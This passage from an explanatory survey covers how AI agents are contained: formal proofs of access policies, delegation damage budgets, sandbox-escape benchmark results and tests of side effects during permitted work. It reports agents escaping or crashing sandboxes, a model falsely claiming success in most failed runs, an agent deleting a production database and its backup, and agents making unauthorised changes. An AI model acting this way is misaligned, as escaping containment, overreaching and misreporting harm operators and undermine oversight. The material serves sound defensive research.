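which means that every request in $A$ is also in $L$. A proof of this covers requests that no tester thought of, and it doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do or how capable it is.

### Checking real access policies

AWS has run such checks on its customers' policies since at least 2018 with a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that Zelkova decides whether one policy is at most as permissive as another. The user writes the limit as a second policy. Zelkova translates both policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here the solver looks for a request that the first policy allows and the limit denies. It either finds one, which the user can inspect, or proves that none exists.

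In their example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Y allows everything that X allows, but Y also lets someone who is neither a student nor an assistant read the answers. A tester who tried requests only from students and assistants would miss this.

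Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds. Few customers will write a second policy to check the first against, so AWS built IAM Access Analyzer on top of Zelkova. The service lists who outside an account can access which resources, and a person decides whether each case is intended. One of the service's solvers, cvc5, handles about a billion calls a day across several Amazon products, according to *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

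AWS later designed a policy language, Cedar, to make this kind of analysis easier. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids certain requests. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe a model of the procedure that decides whether to allow a request. The model is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports proofs, among others, that the procedure denies any request that no rule permits, that one matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, and that the procedure always finishes.

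AWS customers have been able to apply Cedar policies to agents since March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of an error that policy analysis catches. A shop's agent may discount orders of 50 items or more, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then edits the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The agent can now discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy blocked, even though the added condition makes the rule look tighter. The analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive.

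*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes requiring the agent to supply a formal proof that each call respects its contract. A separate program runs the call only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be hard, but the untrusted agent can do it because checking the proof is mechanical.

### A damage budget for a chain of agents

A plain policy treats all permitted requests alike, so it can't express a limit on total damage. Muruaga adds a quantity. Administrators give each resource $r$ a damage score from 0 to 1:

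$$\text{blast}(r) = 0.4 \cdot \text{scope}(r) + 0.4 \cdot \text{irrev}(r) + 0.2 \cdot \text{sens}(r)$$

Here "scope" reflects how many people and systems the resource affects, "irrev" how hard the damage is to undo, and "sens" how sensitive the data is. The weights are defaults. A production database with factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.88. Muruaga's other illustrative scores include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record.

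Agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents, and each agent $p_i$ in such a chain has a budget. Its maximal blast radius is

$$BR_{\max}(p_i) = R(p_i) \cap \{r : \text{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_i)\}$$

where $R(p_i)$ is the set of resources within the agent's scope, $\beta_{\max}$ is its ceiling and $\beta_{\text{consumed}}$ is the budget already spent. So the blast radius is the set of permitted resources whose score still fits the remaining budget. The agent can afford any one of them, though not necessarily all.

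Muruaga's theorem is that a delegate's blast radius never exceeds its delegator's:

$$BR_{\max}(p_i) \subseteq BR_{\max}(p_{i-1})$$

The permission system computes a delegate's scope by taking the delegator's scope and removing whatever the delegate's role doesn't call for, so the delegate's scope can't include anything outside the delegator's. The delegate's budget ceiling is no higher than the delegator's, and everything the delegator has already used counts against the delegate too. The delegate therefore has no more budget left than the delegator, so any resource that fits within the delegate's remaining budget also fits within the delegator's. The same argument applies to each further delegation.

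In the following invented chain, every agent has the same four resources in scope, and each ceiling is 0.7 times the previous one, using Muruaga's default factor.

| Moment | Ceiling | Spent | Left | Resources within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent starts | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | all four |
| It edits the calendar entry | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | calendar, document, customer record |
| Second agent starts | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | calendar, document |
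| It edits the document | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.16 | calendar |
| Third agent starts | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.05 | none |

The theorem fails without the assumption about inherited usage. Suppose the first agent edits the customer record instead and has 0.28 left. A second agent with a ceiling of 0.70 and no recorded usage could then edit the document, which would take more than the first agent has left. The part about narrowing scope is easy to prove, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves a matching result for permissions alone in one line.

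The assumption also has to stay true after the handover. *AgentCap* (2026), another delegation scheme, checks each delegate's limits against a snapshot of the delegator's limits taken at delegation. A snapshot wouldn't be enough for a running budget, because the system has to update both accounts together. If the first agent in the table delegates with 0.86 left and then edits the customer record, it has 0.14 left, but the second agent's old balance of 0.56 still covers the document.

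The theorem as stated compares each delegate only with its own delegator, so it does not limit the combined total when one agent delegates to several. Suppose the first agent delegates to three agents at once, and each keeps its own account and can use 0.40 to edit a document. With the 0.14 already used, the total is 1.34, which exceeds the original ceiling of 1.00 even though no agent has exceeded its own limit. A single account for the whole session would prevent this.

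Muruaga proves a second theorem, about combinations of permitted actions. An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak a file without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system records the types of action taken during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. The first action in a pair is always on record before the second is attempted, so no forbidden pair can occur. The guarantee depends on the list of forbidden pairs being complete. On a benchmark with 544 attempts to steal data, the full list stopped every attempt, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

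Muruaga also tested the software on 99 delegation scenarios of two to eight hops, and all gave the expected result. Nobody has yet checked the theorems by machine, although the first is short enough to check by hand.

### One fault in many agents

Proving a budget for each agent doesn't settle what a fleet of them can do, because they may all fail at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study this with methods from finance. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the paper gives only their own views. In a slightly simplified form of their model, the harm done by agent $k$ is

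$$L_k = M B + \xi_k$$

where $B$ is 1 if a fault strikes the AI model that all the agents share and 0 if it doesn't, $M$ is the harm that fault does through each agent, and $\xi_k$ is harm from the agent's own unrelated mistakes. They then look at the worst episodes, say the worst 5%, and ask how much harm the average agent does in them. As the fleet grows, this figure approaches

$$\frac{M p}{1 - \tau} + \mu$$

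where $p$ is the probability of the shared fault, $1 - \tau$ is the share of episodes that count as the worst, and $\mu$ is the average of $\xi_k$. The formula applies when $p$ is no larger than $1 - \tau$.

With $M = 1$, $p = 0.03$ and $\mu = 0.15$, the average harm over all episodes is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. In a very large fleet, the worst 5% of episodes include every episode with the shared fault. Those episodes make up three-fifths of the worst 5%, so the average harm in that group is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shared fault, the average for the worst 5% would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew, because one agent's bad luck would offset another's good luck. These are averages per agent, so a fleet twice the size does twice the total harm when the fault strikes.

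Nagaraj and Lee apply this to a fleet of coding agents that can change, merge and deploy software. A bad update to the shared model, or a malicious package that every agent loads, could degrade all the agents' judgement at once. Shared credentials also let one compromised agent compromise others. If each compromised agent would compromise two others on average, an outbreak can reach about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into 16 groups with separate credentials limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 5% of the fleet.

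For damage that nobody can undo, such as deleting a production database, they derive a similar floor that accounts for controls. In their example the floor is 0.304, and halving the share of agents exposed to the shared fault reduces it to 0.157. Taking the permission away from the agents altogether brings it close to 0.01. Reviewing the agents' actions afterwards does not change the floor, but this follows from their assumption that such a review comes too late.

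Using different models removes this shared fault, but perhaps not all of the common risk. In another version of Nagaraj and Lee's model, the agents share nothing but react more strongly to one another under stress, and a smaller floor remains. Nagaraj and Lee say that this stronger reaction is an assumption.

The paper presents all its numerical parameters as illustrative, including the probability of the fault, the size of the harm and the values for the coding fleet, so the 0.75 is not a measurement of any real fleet. The most important probability is also the hardest to estimate, because an organisation may have seen one fleet-wide fault in its history or none. The conclusion that a shared fault doesn't average out is much more secure, because it depends only on a fault hitting many agents together.

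### What lies outside the proof

Downstream effects are the largest omission from these proofs. Access policies don't record dependencies, so a proof that an agent can restart only 20 servers stays correct even if one of them is the login server that other systems depend on.

Muruaga's scores can include only the dependencies that someone knows about. Suppose an ordinary server has 0.1 for each factor, which gives a score of 0.10. An administrator who doesn't know what the login server does gives it the same score, while one who does might raise its scope factor to 0.9, for a score of 0.42. An agent with 0.30 left in its budget could restart the login server under the first score but not the second, and the theorem holds in both cases.

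An agent can also cause damage through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's direct blast radius from its effective blast radius, which includes its influence on other agents. In one worked example, the direct radius is 0.055 on the paper's own scale and the effective radius is 0.219, about four times as large.

People choose the numbers, and Muruaga accepts that different security teams may arrive at different restrictions. Adding up the scores is also a judgement. On Muruaga's scale, six calendar entries score a total of 0.84, nearly as much as a production database, and few administrators would consider those losses similar. Even Zelkova's yes-or-no answers involve such choices. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of Zelkova's tests for whether a policy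 is "public" is whether it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses.

A permitted action can be harmful by itself, too. Muruaga's system stopped all data theft on one benchmark, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to do direct harm on the same benchmark succeeded. Each attempt needed only one permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person. Muruaga leaves it to other tools to check the details of individual calls.

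Proofs about a policy also depend on the software that enforces it. Muruaga assumes that no attacker can compromise the gateway, the approval service or the system that confirms identities. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), which presents a Lean-checked model of permissions for agents, is unusually explicit about such assumptions. Its proofs assume that whoever issues permissions is honest, and they don't show that the approval service keeps its records correctly or that the system recovers properly from a crash.

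AWS has used testing to try to close the gap between its proofs and its running code. Cedar's developers feed random inputs to both the Lean model and the working code and compare the results. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes a four-year effort to replace the main AWS authorization engine, which decides about a billion requests a second, with one proved to meet a precise specification. The team then ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests. The two sometimes disagreed because the specification had missed details of how the old engine behaved, and the team went through eight versions before the engines agreed on $10^{15}$ requests. The proof couldn't have revealed these errors, since it established only that the new code met the specification.

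A gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it, so a proof about its policy doesn't cover other open paths, such as a shared package store with its own network connection.

### Which failures a proof removes

Defenders of formal checking can accept all of this and still argue that a proved bound rules out whole classes of failure. AWS assumes that nobody can predict a language model's decisions, so it places the check outside the model and treats the model as untrusted. If the policy gives an agent no way to delete a backup, and the enforcement works, the agent can't delete one even if it is confused, tricked by an attacker or more capable than any model tested so far. Good test results for current models can't guarantee this for the next one.

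Muruaga tested the system in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank, by inserting malicious calls directly into an agent's work to imitate an agent under an attacker's control. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. In separate runs that simulated a person approving high-impact actions, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points. All the settings were synthetic, and Muruaga also designed the system.

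*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a production database and then its backup, using a credential that both systems accepted. An administrator could have checked the permissions before the agent ran to see whether one credential could delete both. The case comes from a single self-report, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

The defenders' argument seems right for any failure that requires a forbidden request. A proof also helps indirectly with downstream effects, because it leaves fewer actions whose consequences engineers have to trace. If it shows that an agent can restart only 20 of 220 servers, engineers still have to check what depends on those 20, but they can ignore direct restarts of the other 200.

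## Laboratory tests of whether agents can leave a sandbox

A proof about an agent's permissions holds only if the software that enforces them works. That software often includes a sandbox, which researchers can test directly by putting an agent inside and telling it to get out. The main test of this kind is SandboxEscapeBench, which the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in March 2026. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* and later added results for newer models.

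### How the test works

The agent works inside a container, where it can run any command. Its instructions say that it is in a container, that its goal is to escape, and that it may do whatever this takes. The researchers built each of the 18 tasks around a publicly known weakness in the container, but the instructions don't reveal what it is.

Deliberately adding the weakness makes a failure easier to interpret. If an agent fails to leave an ordinary container, either the agent was weak or the container was sound. Here the researchers had a working solution for every task, so they knew escape was possible. However, the benchmark measures how well agents exploit an existing weakness, not how often real sandboxes have one. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which compares the security of sandboxing software, draws the same distinction.

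The tasks cover three layers of software. Four concern orchestration, which starts and coordinates containers across machines. Eight concern the runtime, which creates and runs each container, and six concern the kernel that the containers share. Testing all three layers matters because an administrator can configure one correctly and still have a vulnerability in another.

A security expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need. Level 1 tasks take under ten minutes and level 5 tasks take one to two hours. Two other experts graded the tasks without seeing the first grades, and no two experts differed by more than two levels on any task. With these grades, the researchers could report more than a single average, which would not show whether an agent had managed only the easy escapes.

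Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that gets out of the container is still in a second sandbox. The researchers can therefore safely let an escape run to the end instead of stopping the agent early and guessing whether it would have succeeded.

To show that it has escaped the container, the agent must submit the exact text of a line from a file stored outside it, in the virtual machine. Nobody then needs to judge whether the agent escaped. The agent's own report would not be enough, since DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers examined for false claims.

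The file shows that an agent got out but not how, so the researchers read the records of successful runs to check for unintended routes. During development, models found four, which the researchers then closed. Two exploited how the researchers had set up the outer virtual machine, and two used a different known weakness from the one the task was about. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes how easily gaps appear in container setups, even when security-conscious teams design them. These accidental openings may be the most realistic part of the experiment, because nobody planted them.

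### How often the models escaped

Each model had 90 runs, five at every task. The first models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, and the newer ones up to 100 million. The table shows, for some of the models, how many of the runs with a recorded result succeeded.

| Model | Tokens per run | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
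|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 30/30 | 14/34 | 0/10 | 0/15 | 44/89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 24/30 | 0/35 | 0/10 | 0/15 | 24/90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 28/28 | 14/34 | 0/8 | 2/14 | 44/84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 30/30 | 24/35 | 0/10 | 5/15 | 59/90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 28/30 | 23/35 | 0/10 | 7/15 | 58/90 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 30/30 | 30/35 | 3/10 | 13/15 | 76/90 |

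GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their runs. They always succeeded at levels 1 and 2 and succeeded about 40% of the time at level 3. Most of the weaknesses at levels 1 and 2 are configuration mistakes of a kind also found in real developer tools. Marchand and colleagues write that neither model succeeded at level 4 or 5, but their full results include two level 5 successes for Opus 4.5, both on the same task.

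The paper also gives three different overall success rates for Opus 4.5. The main text gives 0.49, which matches 44 successes in all 90 planned runs, including the two at level 5. The full results give 0.52, which matches the same 44 successes in 84 runs. A later passage gives "56% of samples", which matches the share of tasks, rather than runs, that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18).

The distinction matters because the paper compares the 56% with 100% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, but it escaped in 84% of its runs. The improvement was therefore from 10 tasks to 18, or from about half of runs to 84%. It is large by either measure, though some of it may come from a budget 40 times as big.

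These percentages depend on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks, so they don't give the chance that an agent will escape from a particular container. A third of the tasks are at levels 1 and 2, so an agent that solved only those would score 33%. It would score higher on a benchmark with a larger share of easy tasks. The human difficulty grades are only a rough guide to what models find hard. Mythos Preview did far better at level 5 than at level 4, although level 4 has only two tasks.

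### Unable or unwilling

GPT-5.2 escaped about half as often as GPT-5, an earlier model. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made the newer model worse at long tasks, but they say they can't tell without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

Refusals are another likely cause of at least some of the drop, judging by the researchers' own records. GPT-5.2 gave up before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures, while Opus 4.5 never did. Nearly half of GPT-5.2's runs contain wording that resembles a refusal, often a demand for proof of authorisation. The researchers say such refusals explain a large fraction of the failures of the GPT models that produced them.

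Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to keep the two apart. The chance that an agent escapes on a given attempt is

$$e = a \cdot b$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and $b$ is the chance that the boundary lets it succeed. Suppose an agent tries on 2% of its attempts and the boundary gives way half the time, so $e$ is 1%. A more reluctant agent that tries on 0.2% of its attempts has an $e$ of 0.1% in exactly the same sandbox. An administrator who saw only the lower figure might credit the sandbox with an improvement that came from the agent, and would lose it after switching to a more willing model or after an attacker's instructions reached the agent.

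SandboxEscapeBench tells agents to escape, so it mainly measures what they can do and can't show how often an agent with an ordinary task would try. Anthropic apparently tested this in November 2026 by giving agents a dead-end task in a weak container. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a secondhand commentary, reports a rate of 0.6% to 1.6% for the worst kind of misconduct. According to the commentary, Anthropic does not present these figures as a prediction of real-world frequency, and newer models may have behaved more cautiously because they suspected a test.

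### The effect of a larger budget

Agents escaped more often when they could use more tokens. Across all tasks, each tenfold increase in the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so someone who wants an agent to escape can afford many attempts.

This pattern is an average over many weaknesses, and an individual weakness may behave quite differently. On one task, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the agent had to complete a minimum amount of work first. On another, the number of tokens varied widely, which suggests that the agent was searching and that luck played a larger part. Capping the length of each run would help with the first task, but on the second an agent could do nearly as well by starting over several times.

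Marchand and colleagues also repeated the tests with a hint that named the weakness. With small budgets, the hint made both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 much faster, so finding the weakness seems to have been the slow part. With larger budgets, GPT-5 gained little from the hint, while Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on hard tasks. A sandbox that contains an agent only because the agent has not found the weakness may therefore fail once the agent reads a description of it.

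Bouke's model shows why a result at one budget doesn't carry over to another. If the chances are the same on every attempt, the probability that an agent has escaped within $K$ attempts is

$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1 - h)^K\right]$$

where $h$ is the chance that an attempt ends the run in any way, whether by escaping, finishing the task or stopping safely. Take an agent that can't finish its task, and that on each attempt has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of giving up, so $h$ is 2%. Within 10 attempts it escapes with a probability of 9%, and within 100 attempts 43%. The probability never exceeds 50%, because half of all runs end with the agent giving up. If the agent gave up 9% of the time instead, the probability would never exceed 10%.

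The same formula can be used to set a limit on attempts. An organisation that accepts a 5% chance of escape could allow the first agent 5 attempts, since a sixth would raise the probability to 5.7%. The limit per agent would have to be much lower for a fleet. If 20 such agents work independently with 5 attempts each, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63%.

These calculations need values for $e$ and $h$, which published tests rarely supply. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents that work over many steps, and 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing. None of the 102 reported everything the model needs. Both $e$ and $h$ may also change as an agent learns about its surroundings or sees its budget running out, so even good estimates apply only to the budget used in the test. However they vary, a larger budget never lowers the probability of escape.

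A pass therefore applies only to the configuration, model and budget tested. Anyone who reports a pass should state all three and test again when any of them changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Five attempts per task is also a small sample.

The published results cover older models than those now in use. Anthropic described two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as its strongest so far at cyber tasks. Mythos Preview already scored too high on the public tasks for them to show much further improvement, although AISI also keeps a private set, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

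### Failed escapes that broke the sandbox

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent had crashed the sandbox while trying to get out. The same thing happened in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Marchand and colleagues saw no such crashes in the first set of tests, probably because weaker models with smaller budgets seldom got as far as trying riskier escapes.

The researchers score a crash as a failure to escape. They argue that in a real deployment a crash would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act, which is reasonable if escape is the only concern. But a crash is also damage, and a blast-radius limit has to cover it. Of the newer models' 75 crashed runs, 18 took down the outer virtual machine, not just the container or the software that runs it. If ten other teams had containers on that virtual machine, all ten would lose service, and the benchmark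 would still record a failure to escape.

A perfect result on an escape test doesn't mean nothing outside the sandbox was harmed. The crashes also make the newest models' scores harder to interpret. On the harder tasks, their success rates stopped rising as the budget grew, and the researchers can't tell how much of this was due to the agents' ability and how much to sandboxes that broke before the agents had finished.

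### Stronger sandboxes and other ways out

SandboxEscapeBench covers only containers. This is a serious omission for large cloud providers, which typically use stronger isolation, but less so for open-source agents and developers' own machines, where ordinary containers are common. The benchmark also has no monitoring, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would escape while defenders were watching. In other respects it may understate the danger, because the agents tested were simple and had no web search or lasting memory.

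According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says containers alone are generally not a strong security boundary. It recommends isolation by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, as a bare minimum, with a restricted container inside. An agent would then have to break through two different kinds of barrier.

As of June 2026, no equivalent benchmark was known for the stronger types of isolation, according to *AI Code Sandboxes*. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an informal test from August in which a tester at the security firm asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of a virtual machine on the tester's own computer. The post lists three escapes, though the first only crashed the computer. After the tester installed the available updates, the agent got out. The tester then rebuilt the virtual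 machine's software from the latest source code, and the agent worked for about 12 hours and got out again, this time using flaws that nobody had known about.

This is one tester's experience with one model. The computer ran an older version of Linux with some hardware protections switched off, and the agent started outside the virtual machine, which a stricter experiment would not allow. Still, the test makes SandboxEscapeBench's restriction to known weaknesses less reassuring. Installing updates promptly was not enough in this later test, although AISI's first results might suggest it would be, since AISI noted that every escape in them used a weakness that was already public.

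The tester also tried Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine designed for security. The agent did not escape in the time it had, but it made the computer hang. Mythos Preview had also made a machine unusable without escaping.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) says that its GPT-6 Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra escaped a hardened web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The result shows that a current model can defeat a carefully built boundary. It doesn't give an escape rate for the sandboxes that agents run in, because a browser's sandbox is built to contain web pages.

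These results are difficult to compare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test different isolation designs against each other on a shared benchmark. There are good reasons to prefer a minimal virtual machine to a container, but no one has published escape rates for both using the same agent and the same budget.

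An agent may not need to escape its sandbox if another path is open. Of the 15 challenges in *SandboxBench*, a separate set of tests, eight concern escape, three test whether an agent can send data out past a network filter, and four test whether it can find planted credentials. In a July 2026 incident at an outside evaluator, OpenAI's models gained access to the internet. OpenAI attributes this to a misconfigured test environment rather than a sophisticated escape. A container test that used only the file to detect success would not have caught that mistake.

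In response, designers have begun to assume that the agent will take over its sandbox. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervising software in another, and relies on the processor's hardware to keep them apart. All file and network requests go through the second machine, which also holds the credentials and logs, so even an agent that controls its whole virtual machine should be unable to change the rules or erase the logs. On a development board, file operations slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more.

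The guarantee depends on the hardware, its built-in software and the supervising machine all working as intended. The tests measured speed and basic functions rather than resistance to a capable agent. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude denial of service from the guarantee, so an agent inside Airlock might be unable to steal a password or reach an unapproved website but still crash the computer it shares with everyone else.

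## Laboratory tests of damage done during permitted work

An agent can do damage without leaving its sandbox or exceeding its permissions, for example by deleting the wrong files while tidying a server. Companies have lost production databases this way. Researchers study the problem in the laboratory by giving an agent an ordinary task and checking what else has changed when it finishes.

### Comparing the system before and after

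The tester records the state of the system, lets the agent work, records the state again and lists everything that differs. If $D$ is the set of all changes and $T$ is the set of changes the task called for, the side effects are

$$S = D \setminus T$$

which means everything in $D$ that is not in $T$. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space by deleting 400 old log files, and 412 files are missing afterwards. The other 12 are side effects, whatever the agent's own report says.

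In a laboratory, the tester can run the same hour twice, once with the agent and once without it. The run without the agent gives the inaction baseline, which the operator of a live system can only predict. If 12 files disappear in the run with the agent, and 5 of them also disappear in the run without it because a nightly job removes them, only the other 7 count as damage by the agent.

ToolEmu, an earlier test from 2023, used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so there was no real system state to record. Another earlier test, RedCode, covered 19 language models and more than 4,000 cases of code already known to be risky, according to Rashidi's summary. The agents were more likely to reject dangerous operating-system actions than code with subtle bugs. However, most of an agent's work starts from a harmless request rather than the risky kind RedCode uses.

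*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a benchmark that scores side effects during harmless work. It has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and for each one the researchers wrote down which changes the user has authorised. After a run, a program extracts every change the agent made and replays the changes in order on a copy of the starting state. It then checks whether the result meets the user's goal. Separately, it computes

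$$CD = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

where $W$ is the set of changes the agent made, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is the set the user authorised and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ is a small allowance for bookkeeping. The researchers call what remains "collateral damage", though they don't mean it in the military sense. In one example, the user asks the agent to cancel a single meeting in a recurring series. The agent does so and then cancels the whole series too. A test that checked only the requested meeting would count this as a success.

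Examining the agent's actions also catches changes that comparing snapshots from before and after the work would miss. If an agent deletes a file and restores it a minute later, the snapshots match, but anyone who needed the file during that minute could not use it.

### Unauthorised changes in office tasks

The researchers ran 11 models once on every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. In 15.2% of runs the agent made at least one unauthorised change, and in about half of those runs someone outside the organisation could see the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the highest, 25.9%. Completing a large share of tasks didn't guarantee a low rate. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share, about 88%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

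More than half of the violations came from 45 tasks with an ambiguous request. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails have that subject. The instructions tell the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so any change it makes before asking counts as a violation. The models violated this rule in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. The violation rate was lower on the other three kinds of task. It was 11.0% on tasks that might prompt the agent to do something extra, such as commenting on an internal ticket after answering a customer, 7.8% on tasks where it could easily pick the wrong target, and 6.5% on tasks where a change could spread, for example through unrequested invitations to outside partners.

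The paper's main argument is that success at a task hides damage, since 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions, so every run of them counts as having met the goal. Among clear tasks, the share is 4.1%. The paper's totals also imply that when an agent failed a clear task, it made an unauthorised change more than a third of the time. A single mistake can do both, as when an agent replies to the wrong email. A success score therefore misses some damage, but on clear tasks most of the damaging runs also failed the task.

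The most useful comparison for shared infrastructure is between starting states. The researchers report that unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the target was linked to other items, or when related records were in several tools, as when the target stood alone. The table breaks down those rates by type of request. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Starting state | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
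|---|---|---|---|
| Target stands alone | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Outside recipients within reach | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Related records in several tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Target linked to other items | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |

The links made no visible difference when requests were clear. The whole increase came from ambiguous requests, where the agent had to notice that it didn't know which item the user meant. If this holds beyond office software, an organisation with heavily connected systems could prevent a lot of damage by naming the exact target in every request. However, each group of ambiguous requests included only 8 to 13 tasks, and the researchers describe the relationship between starting state and damage only as an association.

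SABENCH is also easier than real work in that each model receives the entire starting state with the request. An agent working on a live system has to discover the state as it goes, and may break a part it never inspected.

### What the comparison misses and what it wrongly flags

A comparison covers only what somebody chose to record. SABENCH leaves out reads, so an agent could open a confidential message without a legitimate reason and still get a perfect score. It also leaves out failed calls, so an attempt to delete the wrong calendar doesn't count if the deletion fails.

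The time of the second recording also matters. Suppose the agent introduces an error into a server's settings file, which the server reads only when it restarts. A tester who records the state five minutes later sees one changed line and a healthy server. The outage happens at the next restart, perhaps weeks later. Waiting longer could help, but no fixed wait covers every delay.

Downstream effects are even harder to test for. Like a dependency map, a test environment contains only the dependent systems its builders knew about, so restarting the login server could look harmless in every snapshot even if it would break a system they left out.

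Even a complete list of changes doesn't show which of them are dangerous. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) consists partly of sequences whose last action looks harmless alone, and whose risk becomes apparent only when a reviewer reconstructs the state of the system. Its researchers use a language model as the reviewer and checked its judgements against those of people and other models, but they can't fully rule out a bias that all the models share. They also point out that they wrote the sequences to be difficult in this way, so the benchmark can't measure how common such cases are in real companies.

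The opposite error is to count changes that do no harm. Programs constantly write logs, timestamps and temporary files, and a raw comparison flags them all. Agents also make harmless changes of their own. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking an agent why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. When he came back a few minutes later, the agent was opening windows in two of his browsers, although he hadn't told it to use a browser. Nothing broke, and the windows were part of a sensible investigation, but a strict comparison would still record them as changes the task hadn't called for.

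SABENCH's rule for ambiguous requests has a similar effect, because an agent that guesses correctly which email the user meant gets the same mark as one that sends the wrong email to a customer. SABENCH states that it measures whether the agent kept to its authorisation, not how much harm followed. The 15.2% therefore can't be compared with a blast-radius limit such as "no more than 20 servers", because checking that limit requires the size of each failure as well as the number of failures. Over-eagerness isn't rare outside SABENCH either. Rashidi cites rates of up to 17.1% for harmless but out-of-scope actions under realistic instructions, and none of the access-control papers in his survey deals with them.

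A cruder check for repair work on cloud systems is whether everything still runs. In AIOpsLab, agents diagnose and fix faults in a running application, and the score for a repair depends on the health of the whole application, not just the part that failed. STRATUS, a repair agent whose developers tested it on AIOpsLab and a similar benchmark, ITBench, undoes an attempted repair if it leaves the system in worse condition. A health check like this would catch a repair that took down the login service, but probably not one that deleted last month's backups, since an application runs fine without them.

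### Destructive-action tests in system cards

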